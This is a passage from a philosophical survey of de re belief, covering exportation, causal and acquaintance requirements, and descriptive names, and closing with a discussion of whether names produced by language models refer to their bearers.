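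As Zyglewicz explains it, Kripke defends step 4 against the objection that nobody has thoughts like that. Kripke holds that a person believes something if he would sincerely agree to it on reflection, even if he has never put it to himself. Ralph would agree once he had untangled the sentence.

Sosa's other defence, that the conclusion is true but misleading, looks much weaker here than it did for the shortest spy. Tayebi (2019) defends the unrestricted rule in *Against Kripke on Unrestricted Exportation*, but even he thinks it unmotivated to say that everyone who believes that Philby is a spy, and is wrong about something, believes the Eiffel Tower to be a spy. He objects that the argument equivocates, and compares it with the following case. Ralph watches Philby at a party, mistakes the water in Philby's glass for a martini, and says "The man drinking a martini is a spy". The only man drinking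 a martini is Jerry, whom Ralph has never noticed. Nobody should infer that Ralph believes Jerry to be a spy, because Ralph was using the description *referentially*, to pick out a man he already had in mind, and not *attributively*, to speak of whoever fits it.

Tayebi makes the same point about Kripke's description. If step 4 uses it referentially, the description stands for Philby, and exportation yields only that Ralph believes Philby to be a spy. If step 4 uses it attributively, step 4 is false, because Ralph has no general belief about whatever fits the description.

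But Ralph surely does have the general belief, or would on reflection. He thinks that Sydney is the capital, so he thinks that whatever fits the description is Philby, and he thinks that Philby is a spy. The deduction is no harder than the one that gave him a belief about the shortest spy. Tayebi doubts this, but replies that even if Ralph has the belief, Kripke has only produced another shortest spy, made stranger by the oddity of that belief. Tayebi underestimates the number of cases. A defender of the unrestricted rule could accept a few reports about extreme members of a class as true but pointless. It is harder to accept such a report for every pair of an identifiable object and a property.

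Kaplan's conditions seem to stop the argument at step 6. The description denotes the tower, but Ralph's beliefs about Philby lead him to think that something fits it and is a spy. If the description is a name of anyone for him, it is a name of Philby. This does not prove that the restriction has to be causal, because Zyglewicz gets the same verdict with a rule that depends only on which of Ralph's descriptions he derived from which others.

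### Devitt's designational condition

Devitt (1981), in *Designation*, extends his theory of names to reports of belief and other attitudes. On this theory, exportation to x is legitimate when a d-chain links x to the term in the believer's thought, meaning that the chain of groundings and borrowings behind the term starts at x. The term does not have to be vivid or describe x accurately. Devitt calls such terms *designational*. In his interview with Reinikainen, he includes proper names, demonstratives such as "that man", and arguably descriptions that speakers use referentially.

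Exporting an ordinary name adds hardly anything to a belief report. As Devitt argued with his example of the several Bruces, even an opaque report is true only if the belief is about the right thing. So if an opaque report that uses a designational term is true, the believer already has a mental term that designates the thing, and exportation only discards the information about how he thinks of it. An attributive description has to stay inside the report, because the report can be true even if the believer has no such mental term.

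"The shortest spy" can't be exported from the belief report because no d-chain runs from that man to Ralph's description. The same is true of "Jack the Ripper" and of "Newman 1", Kaplan's stipulated name for the first child born in the twenty-second century. Kaplan refused to accept any theory of names that would let him acquire beliefs about an unborn child by a solemn declaration, and the two philosophers agree on this point.

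At the party, Ralph's thought goes back to his seeing Philby, so the belief is about Philby, whatever is in the glass. Kripke's contrived description is not a problem for Devitt either. Used attributively, it does not designate, and if Ralph used it to express his thought about Philby, the chain would lead to Philby. Neither use involves a chain leading to the tower, so Devitt can accept Tayebi's distinction without having to deny that Ralph has the general belief.

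Devitt's condition also excludes the murderer in the Holmes case, without appealing to vividness. Holmes has perceived a corpse but not the murderer, and perceiving someone's effects does not ground a term in that person. Kaplan's causal condition is looser. It counts anyone who has left his mark on the believer in the right way, so Kaplan needs vividness to exclude the murderer.

Kaplan and Devitt disagree about people whom the believer knows only by name. Kaplan imagines that Ralph, who has never heard of Ortcutt, reads and believes the headline "Mayor Indicted; B. J. Ortcutt sought by F.B.I." On Kaplan's condition, Ralph does not thereby believe of Ortcutt that the FBI wants him, because although the name is of Ortcutt, a surname and two initials are hardly vivid. On Devitt's condition he does, because he has borrowed the name and a d-chain runs from his thought to Ortcutt. Devitt's result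 fits what Kripke said about Feynman and Newton. It makes beliefs about particular people easy to acquire, though somebody must still have met Ortcutt and passed his name on.

The Metropolis Pyromaniac case is harder for Devitt to explain. The detective has seen the fires but, as far as he knows, has never seen the man who sets them. On Devitt's account, the detective's description has the same status as "Jack the Ripper", so the police chief's remark to the reporters is false, although it sounds perfectly acceptable. Devitt could say that the chief meant only that the detective attributes the fire to whoever set the earlier ones. That is plausible, but Sosa uses the same kind of reinterpretation in the opposite direction, to explain away reports that sound false.

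### One man taken for two

Devitt admits a difficulty that has nothing to do with missing causal links. Ralph might say, in one breath, "The man in the brown hat is a spy, but the man at the beach isn't." Ralph has seen Ortcutt both times, so both of the terms in his thought designate Ortcutt, and both should be exportable. But consider what follows:

1. Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy but the man at the beach isn't.
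2. So, exporting both terms, the man in the brown hat and the man at the beach are such that Ralph believes the one to be a spy and the other not to be.
3. Both are Ortcutt.
4. So Ortcutt is such that Ralph believes him to be a spy and not to be a spy.

Quine avoided this by refusing to combine two separate beliefs into one, but that doesn't help here because Ralph has combined them himself. The problem is even clearer if Ralph says that the man in the brown hat is not the man at the beach. Exportation then seems to show that he believes Ortcutt to be distinct from Ortcutt.

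In *On Removing Puzzles About Belief Ascription*, Devitt calls the exportation rule "otherwise plausible" and says that conjunctive beliefs like Ralph's threaten it in the same way as the false denial of an identity. He refers back to his discussion of that threat in *Thoughts and Their Ascription* (1984). The later paper also suggests a way to accept line 4, by distinguishing two senses in which someone can believe a contradiction. A transparent report classifies Ralph's mental sentence only by what would make it true. Since the two terms stand for one man, nothing could make it true, and in that *semantic* sense he does believe a contradiction. But the sentence in his head contains two different terms, so it does not have the form "a is F and a is not F", and Ralph could not work out by reasoning alone that the terms stand for the same man. Line 4 can therefore be true without Ralph being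 irrational. The opaque report in line 1 is the better guide to what he will say and do.

A reader may still feel that line 4 accuses Ralph of something. Kaplan's notation shows where that impression comes from. These two claims are different:

- ∃α ∃β (α and β each represent Ortcutt to Ralph ∧ Ralph believes ⌜α is a spy and β is not a spy⌝)
- ∃α (α represents Ortcutt to Ralph ∧ Ralph believes ⌜α is a spy and α is not a spy⌝)

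The upper claim is true of Ralph if both of his conceptions are vivid enough. The lower claim is false, and would make him irrational if it were true. Ordinary English can only use "him" for both. Devitt could draw the same distinction by replacing "represents" with "designates".

The same omission makes denials ambiguous. Suppose Ralph begins to have doubts about the man at the beach and suspends judgment on whether he is a spy. "Ralph does not believe Ortcutt to be a spy" might mean that there is *some* way of thinking of Ortcutt on which Ralph doesn't believe it, which is true. It might also mean that there is *no* way of thinking of him on which Ralph does, which is false because Ralph still believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy. Kaplan argues that raising the standard of vividness cannot remove such cases unless it becomes so high that we no longer count as having beliefs about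 most of our closest friends. We never know everything about someone, so we can encounter the same person twice without realizing it.

Possible-worlds treatments of belief face the problem for a different reason. Aloni points out that a variable in standard modal logic picks out the same individual in every world, so the logic contains the principle x = y → □ x = y. If □ is read as belief, this principle implies that nobody can ever take one man for two. Her remedy is to make the truth of a belief report depend on which ways of identifying people are in use in the conversation.

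Sometimes even the opaque report cannot distinguish the two ways of thinking. In another of Kripke's cases, Peter learns "Paderewski" as the name of a pianist and later hears it used for a Polish prime minister. He doubts that politicians are musical, so he assumes that these are two men, but they are the same man. Peter believes of Paderewski that he had musical talent and also that he had none, and we have only one name for reporting both beliefs. Devitt suggests saying that Peter believes that Paderewski, *qua* pianist, had talent, and that Paderewski, *qua* politician, had none. He thinks English has no neater way of saying this because people rarely need one.

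The opposite mistake, taking two people for one, does more damage to exportation. Suppose Fred deceives Ralph by introducing a man called Wyman to him as "Ortcutt", and Ralph adds what he sees to what he has already heard about the real Ortcutt. Ralph now has a single mental term with causal chains to two men. Devitt says the reference of such a term is indeterminate, in which case there may be no single man to whom it can be exported. Kaplan would look for accurate cores within Ralph's muddled conception. If there is a vivid enough core for each man, Ralph has beliefs about both.

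## Whether de re belief needs a causal link

Kaplan and Devitt both refuse to export a name unless a causal chain connects the believer's term to its bearer. Their rules concern reports, but they rest on a thesis about belief, the *causal requirement*:

> S has a *de re* belief about x only if a causal link connects x to the representation on which S's belief rests.

The causal requirement makes a link necessary for de re belief, but a link may not be enough, as the case of Holmes and the murderer suggests. Recent writers mostly discuss the requirement as a condition on *singular thought*, roughly, thinking with a particular thing in mind. Bell (2023), in *Singular Thought*, argues that philosophers use that term for several different notions and sees no neutral way to define it.

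### What the requirement explains

The causal requirement explains why Ralph has no *de re* belief about the shortest spy, who played no part in how Ralph arrived at his description. Tyler Burge drew a related contrast in "Belief De Re" (1977). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, the content of a *de dicto* belief consists entirely of concepts, as "the shortest spy" does, while a *de re* belief is not completely conceptual. When someone sees a red ball and thinks "that red sphere", the concepts are "red" and "sphere", but the thinker's relation to the ball makes the thought about that particular ball. Burge also argued that a creature could have *de re* beliefs without *de dicto* ones, but not the other way round, at a time when many philosophers hoped to reduce *de re* belief to *de dicto* belief.

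A causal link also explains how a belief can be about a thing that it gets wrong. Recanati (2009), in *Singular Thought*, uses the idea of a mental file, a stored body of information that a thinker treats as being about one object. His own file on Mont Blanc includes the entries "4000 metres high" and "the tallest mountain in Europe". The first is about 800 metres too low, and the second is also wrong if Europe includes the western Caucasus, because Mount Elbrus is taller. If the file referred to whatever fits the second entry, Recanati would then have been thinking about Elbrus. He holds that the file is about Mont Blanc because the information in it, accurate or not, came from Mont Blanc.

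Finally, the causal requirement distinguishes between beliefs about look-alike objects. In *Other Bodies* (1982), Burge imagines Alfred, who correctly believes of an apple that it is wholesome. If a different apple had been there instead, identical in appearance but rotten inside, Alfred would have had the same experiences and dispositions to act, but his belief would have been about the rotten apple, and false. Burge thinks that Alfred's state of mind is the same in both situations, and that his relation to the apple determines whether he is right but has no direct bearing on why he acts as he does or whether he is rational.

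A description theorist can try to explain the mountain and the apples by including the relation in the description. John Searle's version for a visible mountain is roughly "the peak that is causing this visual experience". Recanati objects that to understand "That peak is less than 4000 metres high", a hearer has to look at the peak herself, not merely work out that the speaker is looking at some peak or other. The description theorist could answer that when she looks, she forms her own relational description. Recanati also objects that a thinker can stand in a relation to a thing without having any thoughts about that relation. This objection, which Kripke's followers also make about names, is harder to answer.

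### Acquaintance and mental files

Recanati calls the link *acquaintance*, a term he takes from Russell. Russell came to think that acquaintance excludes all mistakes about identity. Since someone can look at Mont Blanc without realising which mountain it is, he concluded that people are acquainted only with such things as themselves and their own sense data, not with mountains or even their friends. Recanati thinks Russell went wrong by leaving no room for different ways of being acquainted with the same thing. Recanati counts a thinker as acquainted with an object if she stands in a relation to it that lets her gain information from it. Seeing a thing, holding it, and hearing about it through a chain of speakers all count.

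Files depend on these relations. Someone who notices an unfamiliar peak opens a temporary file that lasts while she keeps the peak in view. Its contents then go into other files. A file labelled "Mont Blanc" lasts longer and takes in information from any source, such as a view, a map or a conversation. On this account, Ralph has two files on Ortcutt. Because a file's purpose is to store information from an object, Recanati thinks a file with no such source lacks something it ought to have.

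### Neptune, Julius and Newman 1

Descriptive names test the causal requirement because people can introduce them without having met or heard of the bearer. Examples include Leverrier's "Neptune", Kaplan's "Newman 1" and Gareth Evans's "Julius", which Evans stipulated as a name for whoever invented the zip. The bearers differ in how much they had affected the people who named them. Neptune had disturbed the orbit of Uranus, and the inventor of the zip is a remote cause of every zip Evans used. Newman 1 is not yet born and has had no effect on anyone.

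Evans denied that "Julius" enables anyone to think anything new. Someone who accepts "Julius is F" has the same evidence as someone who accepts "The inventor of the zip is F", and both will expect, do and infer the same things. Donnellan argued similarly that introducing the name "Neptune" did not give Leverrier *de re* beliefs about the planet. If it had, he would have come to know, just by introducing the name, that Neptune was disturbing Uranus if any one planet was. That looks like a fact of astronomy, which nobody can learn by stipulation.

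Dorr accepts the kind of conclusion that Donnellan finds absurd. He argues that a description that can be exported from a belief report can almost always be exported from a knowledge report too, even when the knowledge requires no evidence. He considers such knowledge common and unmysterious. If he is right, Leverrier's new knowledge would be no great achievement, because he would have it only in the sense in which people in a conversation could already credit him with beliefs about the planet.

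Kaplan changed his mind about descriptive names. In 1968 he denied that he could acquire beliefs about Newman 1 by declaration. By 1989 he held that language, including names introduced by a description, widens the range of what people can think. He said that if someone had predicted Aristotle's birth and named him a year in advance, "Aristotle" would still have had all the usual powers of a name. He added that people rarely introduce such names without a good reason.

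Recanati partly agrees with him, which is surprising because Recanati defends acquaintance. He argues that a thinker may open a file before she is acquainted with its object, provided she expects to become acquainted with it. Leverrier expected astronomers to find the planet he had predicted, and they did, so on Recanati's view he could think about Neptune itself before anyone had seen it. In 1859 Leverrier used much the same method to introduce "Vulcan" for a planet between Mercury and the Sun. There is no such planet, so that file never had an object.

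Recanati says that if acquaintance never comes about, reference doesn't either. Suppose Leverrier had made the same calculations and introduced the same name, but bad weather and lack of interest had prevented anyone from ever observing the planet through a telescope. On this view, he would have had no belief about Neptune, although nothing about him or the planet would have been different on the day he named it. It is odd that what Leverrier believed in 1846 should depend on whether anyone later observed the planet.

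### Having one thing in mind

Crane (2011), in *The Singularity of Singular Thought*, focuses instead on the role a thought plays for the thinker. A man who finds his wallet missing thinks that someone stole it. He has nobody in mind, and his thought would be true even if a team of pickpockets had done it. Then he sees another man leaving the table and acting suspiciously, and thinks "that man stole my wallet". Crane describes him as now aiming at one particular object. On Crane's account, this aim makes a thought singular, even if the object doesn't exist. "Vulcan might appear tonight" seems to express the same kind of thought as "Neptune might appear tonight", though only Neptune exists. Crane therefore distinguishes singular thought from *de re* thought, which philosophers normally take to involve a relation to something real. A condition on *de re* belief based on his account must also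 require that the object exists.

Robin Jeshion, whose work Crane and Recanati both discuss, agrees that such thoughts require a mental file, but holds that a person opens one only for something that matters to their plans, feelings or motives. In one of her examples, a man adopted as a child says of his biological mother that he would do anything to meet her. He has no memories of her and no reports from anyone who knew her, yet it would be strange to say that he has nobody in mind.

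Crane finds the example effective against acquaintance, but it does little to undermine the causal requirement. The woman gave birth to the man, which is clearly a causal link. There may even be a chain of communication, if someone at the adoption agency met her and spoke to his new parents. Jeshion's other favourite examples, such as the Unabomber before the police identified him, have the same weakness, because these people left traces. Recanati points out that a convincing counterexample would need someone with no link to the thinker at all, like Newman 1, and that few people have a clear intuition that the namer is thinking of a particular child. Crane thinks the namer isn't, because the thought just happens to pick out whoever fits the description, which Crane takes to be the mark of a general thought.

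A further difficulty is that Alfred's thought plays the same role whichever apple is in front of him, so its role can show that he has one apple in mind but not which one. Someone who explains de re belief by role must therefore also say what selects the apple, and the obvious answer is that Alfred is looking at it.

### When the answer depends on the conversation

Another approach starts from belief reports. Sosa's case of the arsonist in Metropolis suggests that the truth of a report can vary with the context, and Dorr adds another example. David Hume published *A Treatise of Human Nature* anonymously in 1739. In a discussion of the book's reception, it seems right to say that many of its early readers believed its author to be an atheist, and to mean this as a claim about Hume. It also seems right to say, when discussing his anonymity, that only a few friends had any idea that Hume had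 written a book. The two remarks sound absurd together, because it is hard to see how readers who didn't believe Hume to be the author could have come to believe him to be an atheist.

Sosa tentatively kept unrestricted exportation, so for him context and interest affect only whether a report is acceptable to make. That explains why some true reports sound false, but he has more trouble explaining why some false denials sound true. As Dorr notes, many denials that seem fine are literally false on Sosa's view, and the arsonist's assurance to his wife would be one of them.

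Both versions leave open what has to be going on in the believer. Dorr says explicitly that he is studying what people say in ordinary English with words such as "believe" and "know", and that he sets aside the mental states that make those statements true. Someone could therefore agree with him about every report and still hold that those mental states require a causal link.

### No special relation

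In *Response* (2014), Hawthorne and Manley defend *liberalism*, the view that there is no general requirement to be acquainted with a particular thing in order to think about it. They accept that some thoughts involve their objects in a special way and others merely describe them, but they think the difference lies in the thought's form. Suppose someone looking at Fido thinks "The dog I am currently perceiving is happy". A causal relation explains why her thought concerns Fido, but the thought is general, and she could have had it about another dog. So a relation to the object is not enough for singular form. Hawthorne and Manley also see no reason why it should be necessary. A name such as "Julius" differs in form from the description that introduced it, so the thought that goes with the name might have singular form too.

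Their simplest counterexample is a belief about tomorrow. Nobody has perceived tomorrow, and no chain of speakers connects us to it. Yet someone who thinks tomorrow will be a great day seems to think about that day as directly as someone who thinks yesterday was one. Burge's condition can accommodate this because it requires a contextual relation, and tomorrow stands in one to today. The causal requirement as stated rules out such a belief being de re, since tomorrow has not caused anything yet.

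An argument from belief reports for the same conclusion is less successful. According to Recanati, Hawthorne and Manley proposed in an earlier draft of their book that a belief report with a name or pronoun inside the "that" clause is true only if the believer has a singular thought. Recanati's counterexample is John, who believes that every six-year-old can learn to play tennis in ten lessons. John has never heard of Ann, a six-year-old, but someone who meets her can tell her "John believes that you can learn to play tennis in ten lessons", and in a sense this is true. By Recanati's account, Hawthorne accepted at a seminar in 2008 that John therefore has a singular thought about Ann. It seems better to give up the principle, because John has a general belief about six-year-olds and the speaker has applied it to one of them.

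Hawthorne and Manley also say that acquaintance has a "pretty dismal record" as an explanatory tool, and challenge its defenders to write down a theory in which it explains something. According to a review of their book, *The Reference Book*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they argue that the difference between believing that there are spies and suspecting someone in particular can be explained without acquaintance. The case of Alfred and the apples answers their challenge better than the spy case, because something has to explain why Alfred's belief is about one apple and not its double. But a liberal can accept a causal explanation there and still deny that every belief about a particular thing needs one. Liberalism also doesn't imply that every description can be exported, so Kripke's collapse argument doesn't refute it.

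### Numbers

Numbers cause nothing, so the causal requirement implausibly rules out beliefs about the number six. A more instructive problem comes from an example of Diana Ackerman's, which Heylen discusses in *The epistemic significance of numerals*. The example concerns perfect numbers, which are equal to the sum of their proper divisors. The smallest is six, since 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. John hears a mathematician say that there are perfect numbers but leaves before she gives an example. He knows that if there are any, one of them is the smallest, so he believes that the smallest perfect number is a perfect number. But there is no number that he believes to be perfect.

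This case has the same problem as the shortest spy, but the lack of a causal link can't explain it. If John later learns that six is perfect, he acquires a belief about six, even though six has had no more effect on him than before. The difference is that he now has the numeral. Kripke calls a term a *buck-stopper* if one can know which number it stands for without further calculation. Someone who asks which positive number equals its own square can still ask which number that is after hearing "the product of that number with itself", but not after hearing "one".

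Philosophers disagree about which numerals do this. Ackerman admits binary and Roman numerals, while Kripke privileges decimals. Rudolf Carnap mentioned only the notation that builds every number from zero by repeatedly taking the next one, as in 0, s(0), s(s(0)). The numeral for 92,648 in that notation fills tens of pages, so it is doubtful that it tells anyone which number it names. Heylen uses mathematical induction to explain why these numerals are privileged. Induction is the principle that if zero has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. Heylen proves that if induction also covers statements about what someone knows, then these numerals can be exported from reports of knowledge, but terms such as "three times four" cannot.

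Burge allowed for *de re* beliefs without perception from the start. His later condition requires a non-descriptive way of referring to the thing and an ability to make immediate judgments about it. People can have that ability with small numbers. A defender of the causal requirement can likewise limit it to things that have effects. This limit is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from the shortest spy, because two very similar puzzles then have unrelated explanations.

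### How the views compare

The table shows whether, on each view, someone who uses the name or numeral has a *de re* belief about the thing it refers to. "Possible" means the view does not rule this out.

| What the belief needs | "Neptune" before the sighting | "Julius" | "Newman 1" | Numbers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance already in place | No | No | No | Only as an exception | Excludes tomorrow |
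| Acquaintance in place or rightly expected | Yes | Only if acquaintance follows | Only if acquaintance follows | Only as an exception | Makes present belief depend on later events |
| The right role in thought | Yes | Not from the naming alone | No | Yes, if the thinker has one number in mind | Doesn't settle which of two look-alikes the belief is about |
| Whatever the context of the report demands | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Leaves the believer's state unexplained |
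| No special relation | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Leaves open what gives a thought its singular form |

The case for a causal link is strongest when several real things could equally well be the object of the belief, or when the believer's description fits the wrong one. No other view in the table better explains which thing such a belief is about. The case for requiring a causal link for every *de re* belief is much weaker. Beliefs about tomorrow and the number six are clear exceptions, and the verdicts on Neptune depend on how much weight one gives to the planet's effects on Uranus.

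### Contact through other people's words

A believer who has seen Peano and one who has only read about him both have a causal link to him. If the believer had to have perceived the object, no living historian could have a belief about Julius Caesar, and hardly any present defenders of the causal requirement want that. Recanati quotes an early statement of the alternative by Peter Geach, who wrote in 1969 that the acquaintance behind a name may be "mediate, not immediate". Plato knew Socrates, Aristotle knew Plato, Theophrastus knew Aristotle, and so on down to the present. Geach compared this chain with the Catholic doctrine that a man is a true bishop if a chain of consecrations leads back to the Apostles, whether or not he knows of it. Kent Bach, who also defends a causal condition, accepts chains of representations too, as long as they begin with someone's perception.

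Contact through words may even require less accuracy than perception does. Burge holds that a perceiver refers to a thing only if she attributes something true to it, even if it is just that the thing is a solid body she can track. He does not apply this condition when someone relies on other people to refer. This exception suits names, since someone who learned the name "Peano" from others may be wrong about the man in every respect and still refer to him.

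A system trained only on text can be connected to Peano only through other people's words. The disputes over Julius and Newman 1 therefore matter less for it than they first seem to, since "Peano" reaches it from writers who were connected to him. If that connection carries over to the system, it meets the causal requirement. But Recanati adds that a relation counts as acquaintance only if the thinker's cognitive equipment lets her use it to gain information. The parrot that says "Peano was Italian" is also at the end of a chain that leads back to Peano, but it can't use that chain to learn anything about him.

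## Whether names in a model's output inherit their reference

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that words alone cannot teach a system what language is about. Koch retells their best-known example, a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. Bender and Koller hold that even if the octopus learns to imitate perfectly how people use the word "coconut", it doesn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect what people say to any coconuts. They think a language model is in the same position, however much it learns about which words occur near each other.

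Their argument concerns what a system can learn. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether such a system could produce meaningful sentences, and that they had more than reference in mind when they wrote about meaning. But it is easy to turn their point into an argument about names:

1. A language model receives nothing but strings of symbols.
2. The shapes and order of symbols do not determine what they refer to.
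3. So the names that the model produces do not refer to anything.

Line 1 is true of a model trained on text alone, and nobody disputes line 2. But line 3 follows only if a name's reference has to come from something its user has access to. Koch points out that the octopus test, like the description theory, requires whoever uses a word to be able to tell the thing it refers to from other things. People who can't tell Feynman from Gell-Mann don't meet that requirement either.

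### Luke's one-sentence article

Luke, the student who texts that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, can be almost as ignorant as the octopus. Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that he had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article, which said that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is therefore false, and it fits Gödel. Yet he says something false about Peano in his text, not something true about Gödel. He might infer from the article that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", but even that could be wrong. If both men went by "Georg Kreisel" during their lives and acquired their present names later, Luke would still be referring to Peano.

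From cases like this they build a reply to the argument about symbols:

1. A person can refer to someone by name without having met him, knowing anything distinctive about him, or being able to tell him from other people.
2. What connects the person's word to its bearer is the history of the word in a speech community.
3. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
4. The model's own uses of the words continue those histories in the right way.
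5. So the names in the model's output refer to their usual bearers.

Line 2 draws on Hilary Putnam as well as Kripke. Putnam observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the remark is false, so "beech" refers to beeches even when that person uses it. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ rather than H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water", but their words referred to different liquids because each word had a history involving a different liquid.

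Line 3 answers the original argument. The word "Peano" in an encyclopedia is both a string of symbols and a use of a name whose history leads back to a man. The model has no access to that history, but neither does Luke. He would trace the name to whoever proved incompleteness, and this mistake doesn't change whom he refers to when he uses it.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have established line 4. Their evidence for it is that current models converse in linguistically ordinary ways, which places them nearer to Luke than to the ants. This evidence is weak, because the sceptic already grants that the imitation is good. They are more convincing when they answer objections. One objection is that a person who uses "elm" must at least be able to infer that an elm is a tree, but models learn such connections between words. Another is that only a speaker's intention could settle whether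 "Kim won't eat the kiwi" concerns a fruit or a bird. They reply that the surrounding sentences can settle it, and so can the model's internal representations. They cite work on an earlier model, BERT, whose representations of an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for its different senses. They leave open whether continuing a name's history requires an intention.

Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is through a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves, which he gradually learns to use competently. If he writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, he seems to have referred to Peano. The example shows that extreme isolation does not prevent reference. It gives less support to line 4, because Izzy is human and presumably means it when he writes "Get me out of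 here!" Most people would count him as a member of the speech community as much for that reason as for his fluency.

If the argument works, a text-trained system is connected closely enough to Peano for its words to be about him. That removes one obstacle to crediting the system with *de re* beliefs, but it doesn't show that the system has any, since a parrot can say "Peano was Italian" without believing it.

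### What training preserves

Koch tries to establish what Mandelkern and Linzen leave open, while assuming that models have no mental states. He separates two parts of Kripke's picture, in which somebody fixes what a name refers to and later speakers pass that reference on. A model without senses can't fix a name's reference by pointing at anyone. It could perhaps introduce a name by description, as Leverrier did with "Neptune", and leave its users to take it up. But most names in its output were already in use, so the important question is whether training passes on their reference.

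Repeating a name one has heard is not enough to inherit its reference, as the aardvark called "Napoleon" shows. Koch thinks that something must ensure continuity between earlier uses of the name and the new user's own. He argues that a model's design does this, as an intention does for people when they learn a name. Suppose a writer connected to Peano by the usual chain writes "Peano was Italian", and developers include the sentence in the training text. Training makes the model a little more likely to continue "Peano was" as that writer did. After many such sentences, the model tends to put the name where people talking about Peano would, and to surround it with the words they would use. When it later produces the name, it continues their practice. Koch attributes this mainly to the first stage of training, on text, rather than the later ones.

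On this reading, Kripke required an intention only to exclude speakers who depart from a name's existing use. Developers can exclude such departures by building a system that doesn't make them. Koch grants that it is contingent whether systems conform to existing use, since someone could train one to use names differently.

Today's models do sometimes depart from the use of names in their training text. If a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon, the chatbot will use the name for the aardvark from then on. This is consistent with Koch's view, which allows that a chatbot can also pick up a name from a message and use it with the sender's reference for the rest of the chat. But it means that training alone does not settle what a name in a given answer refers to.

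Koch extends the argument to words such as "water" and "gold", which apply to anything of the same kind as certain samples. People pass these words on in the same way as names, so a model can inherit their reference too. Words for social kinds, such as "money", may also work like this.

This account would give someone who thinks that models have *de re* beliefs a fairly definite causal chain, from Peano through the people who wrote about him to the network's parameters. But Koch argues only for semantic reference. He has some sympathy for the view that a model itself always refers to whatever its words refer to, but he doesn't defend it. He also works on the assumption that the model has no beliefs.

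### Water and oxygen

All this presupposes that a word's history can determine what it refers to. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag uses the term *naive externalism* for the view that history alone determines reference. He acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view, but thinks their optimism depends on it.

His objection comes from the theory of explanation. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one in ten of them. Suppose John has paresis, while José and Maryan, who never had untreated syphilis, do not. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and they don't. It identifies a difference between him and them, though the explanation is incomplete because most people with untreated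 syphilis never develop paresis.

Ostertag applies this to "water". The word's history can explain why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because H₂O figures in that history and XYZ doesn't. But the history can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. All H₂O contains oxygen, so oxygen was present whenever people used the word in front of some water, including at any baptism.

Ostertag considers whether deference to experts could help. Chemists call pure H₂O "water" and do not call pure oxygen "water". But they also ask for a glass of water like everyone else, and their use of the word varies even in the laboratory. A chemist who asks for water to make a warm bath for a reaction will accept ordinary water, but in an isotope-sensitive experiment the same request means something stricter. A theory would have to specify which of these uses the rest of us defer to, and Ostertag doubts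 that it could do so without mentioning what people believe or intend.

One might reply that the question "Why does 'water' refer to H₂O?" need not imply any contrast. Ostertag responds that the answer "because its use traces back to H₂O" explains little once everyone agrees that its use also traces back to oxygen.

The same difficulty arises for names. Peano's head was present whenever anyone met him, just as the kitten's face was in view when somebody named the kitten. But this seems to be a problem about the start of the chain. People settled that "Peano" named the man and not his head long before anyone trained a language model, probably by thinking of him as a person. The model only has to take over that reference, just as a reader of von Nissen's biography can take over the reference of "Mozart" without settling which part of him the name belongs to.

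Ostertag could accept this reply, because it gives the namers' thoughts a role and so concedes that history alone is not enough. His separate worry is that Kripke required an intention at every link, not just the first. He agrees that nothing in principle prevents a model's names from referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds. The remaining dispute is about what has to happen when a name passes from one user to the next, which Koch's account of training is meant to explain.

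The oxygen case also matters for *de re* belief. If a causal chain leads to several things, the chain alone can't determine which of them a belief is about.

### Do words refer at all?

Suppose a model writes a biography of Peano that contains some errors. If "Peano" refers to nobody, then the errors are not false and the rest is not true. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, treat this as a reason to want the name to refer, since otherwise readers could only compare their own interpretations. They begin by accepting Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for a narrow class of words that includes names, but they deny that it extends to "democracy" or "love", whose histories do not lead back to any object, or to "here" and "us", which depend on the speaker's location and intentions.

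This restriction does not affect Peano, and Koch's extension to social kinds might cover some of the other words. But Baggio and Murphy then take back most of what they granted. They are *internalists*, who hold that meaning depends on the speaker's mind and not on links between words and things. On their view, a word is something like an instruction to the mental systems used for thinking and planning. People, rather than words themselves, refer to things, with the help of intentions and an inner model of the world. Luke's text and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and the difference is that the reader suspects an intention behind Luke's text. Baggio and Murphy conclude that neither language models nor their words refer, because the models lack both intentions and the mental structures that connect human language to the world.

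They add that a model's inputs hardly have histories of use. The software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" may not be the kind of thing that has a history. That is fair, but a printer also sets "Peano" as five separate letters, none of which refers to him. The history belongs to the whole name, which the model reliably puts back together.

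Another of Baggio and Murphy's examples seems to help Mandelkern and Linzen. They imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, which became as accurate and fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. Baggio and Murphy think it obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree that this model's words would not refer and could explain why, since no ant has ever talked about Peano. An internalist who thinks that neither model's words refer has to treat this difference in their histories as irrelevant.

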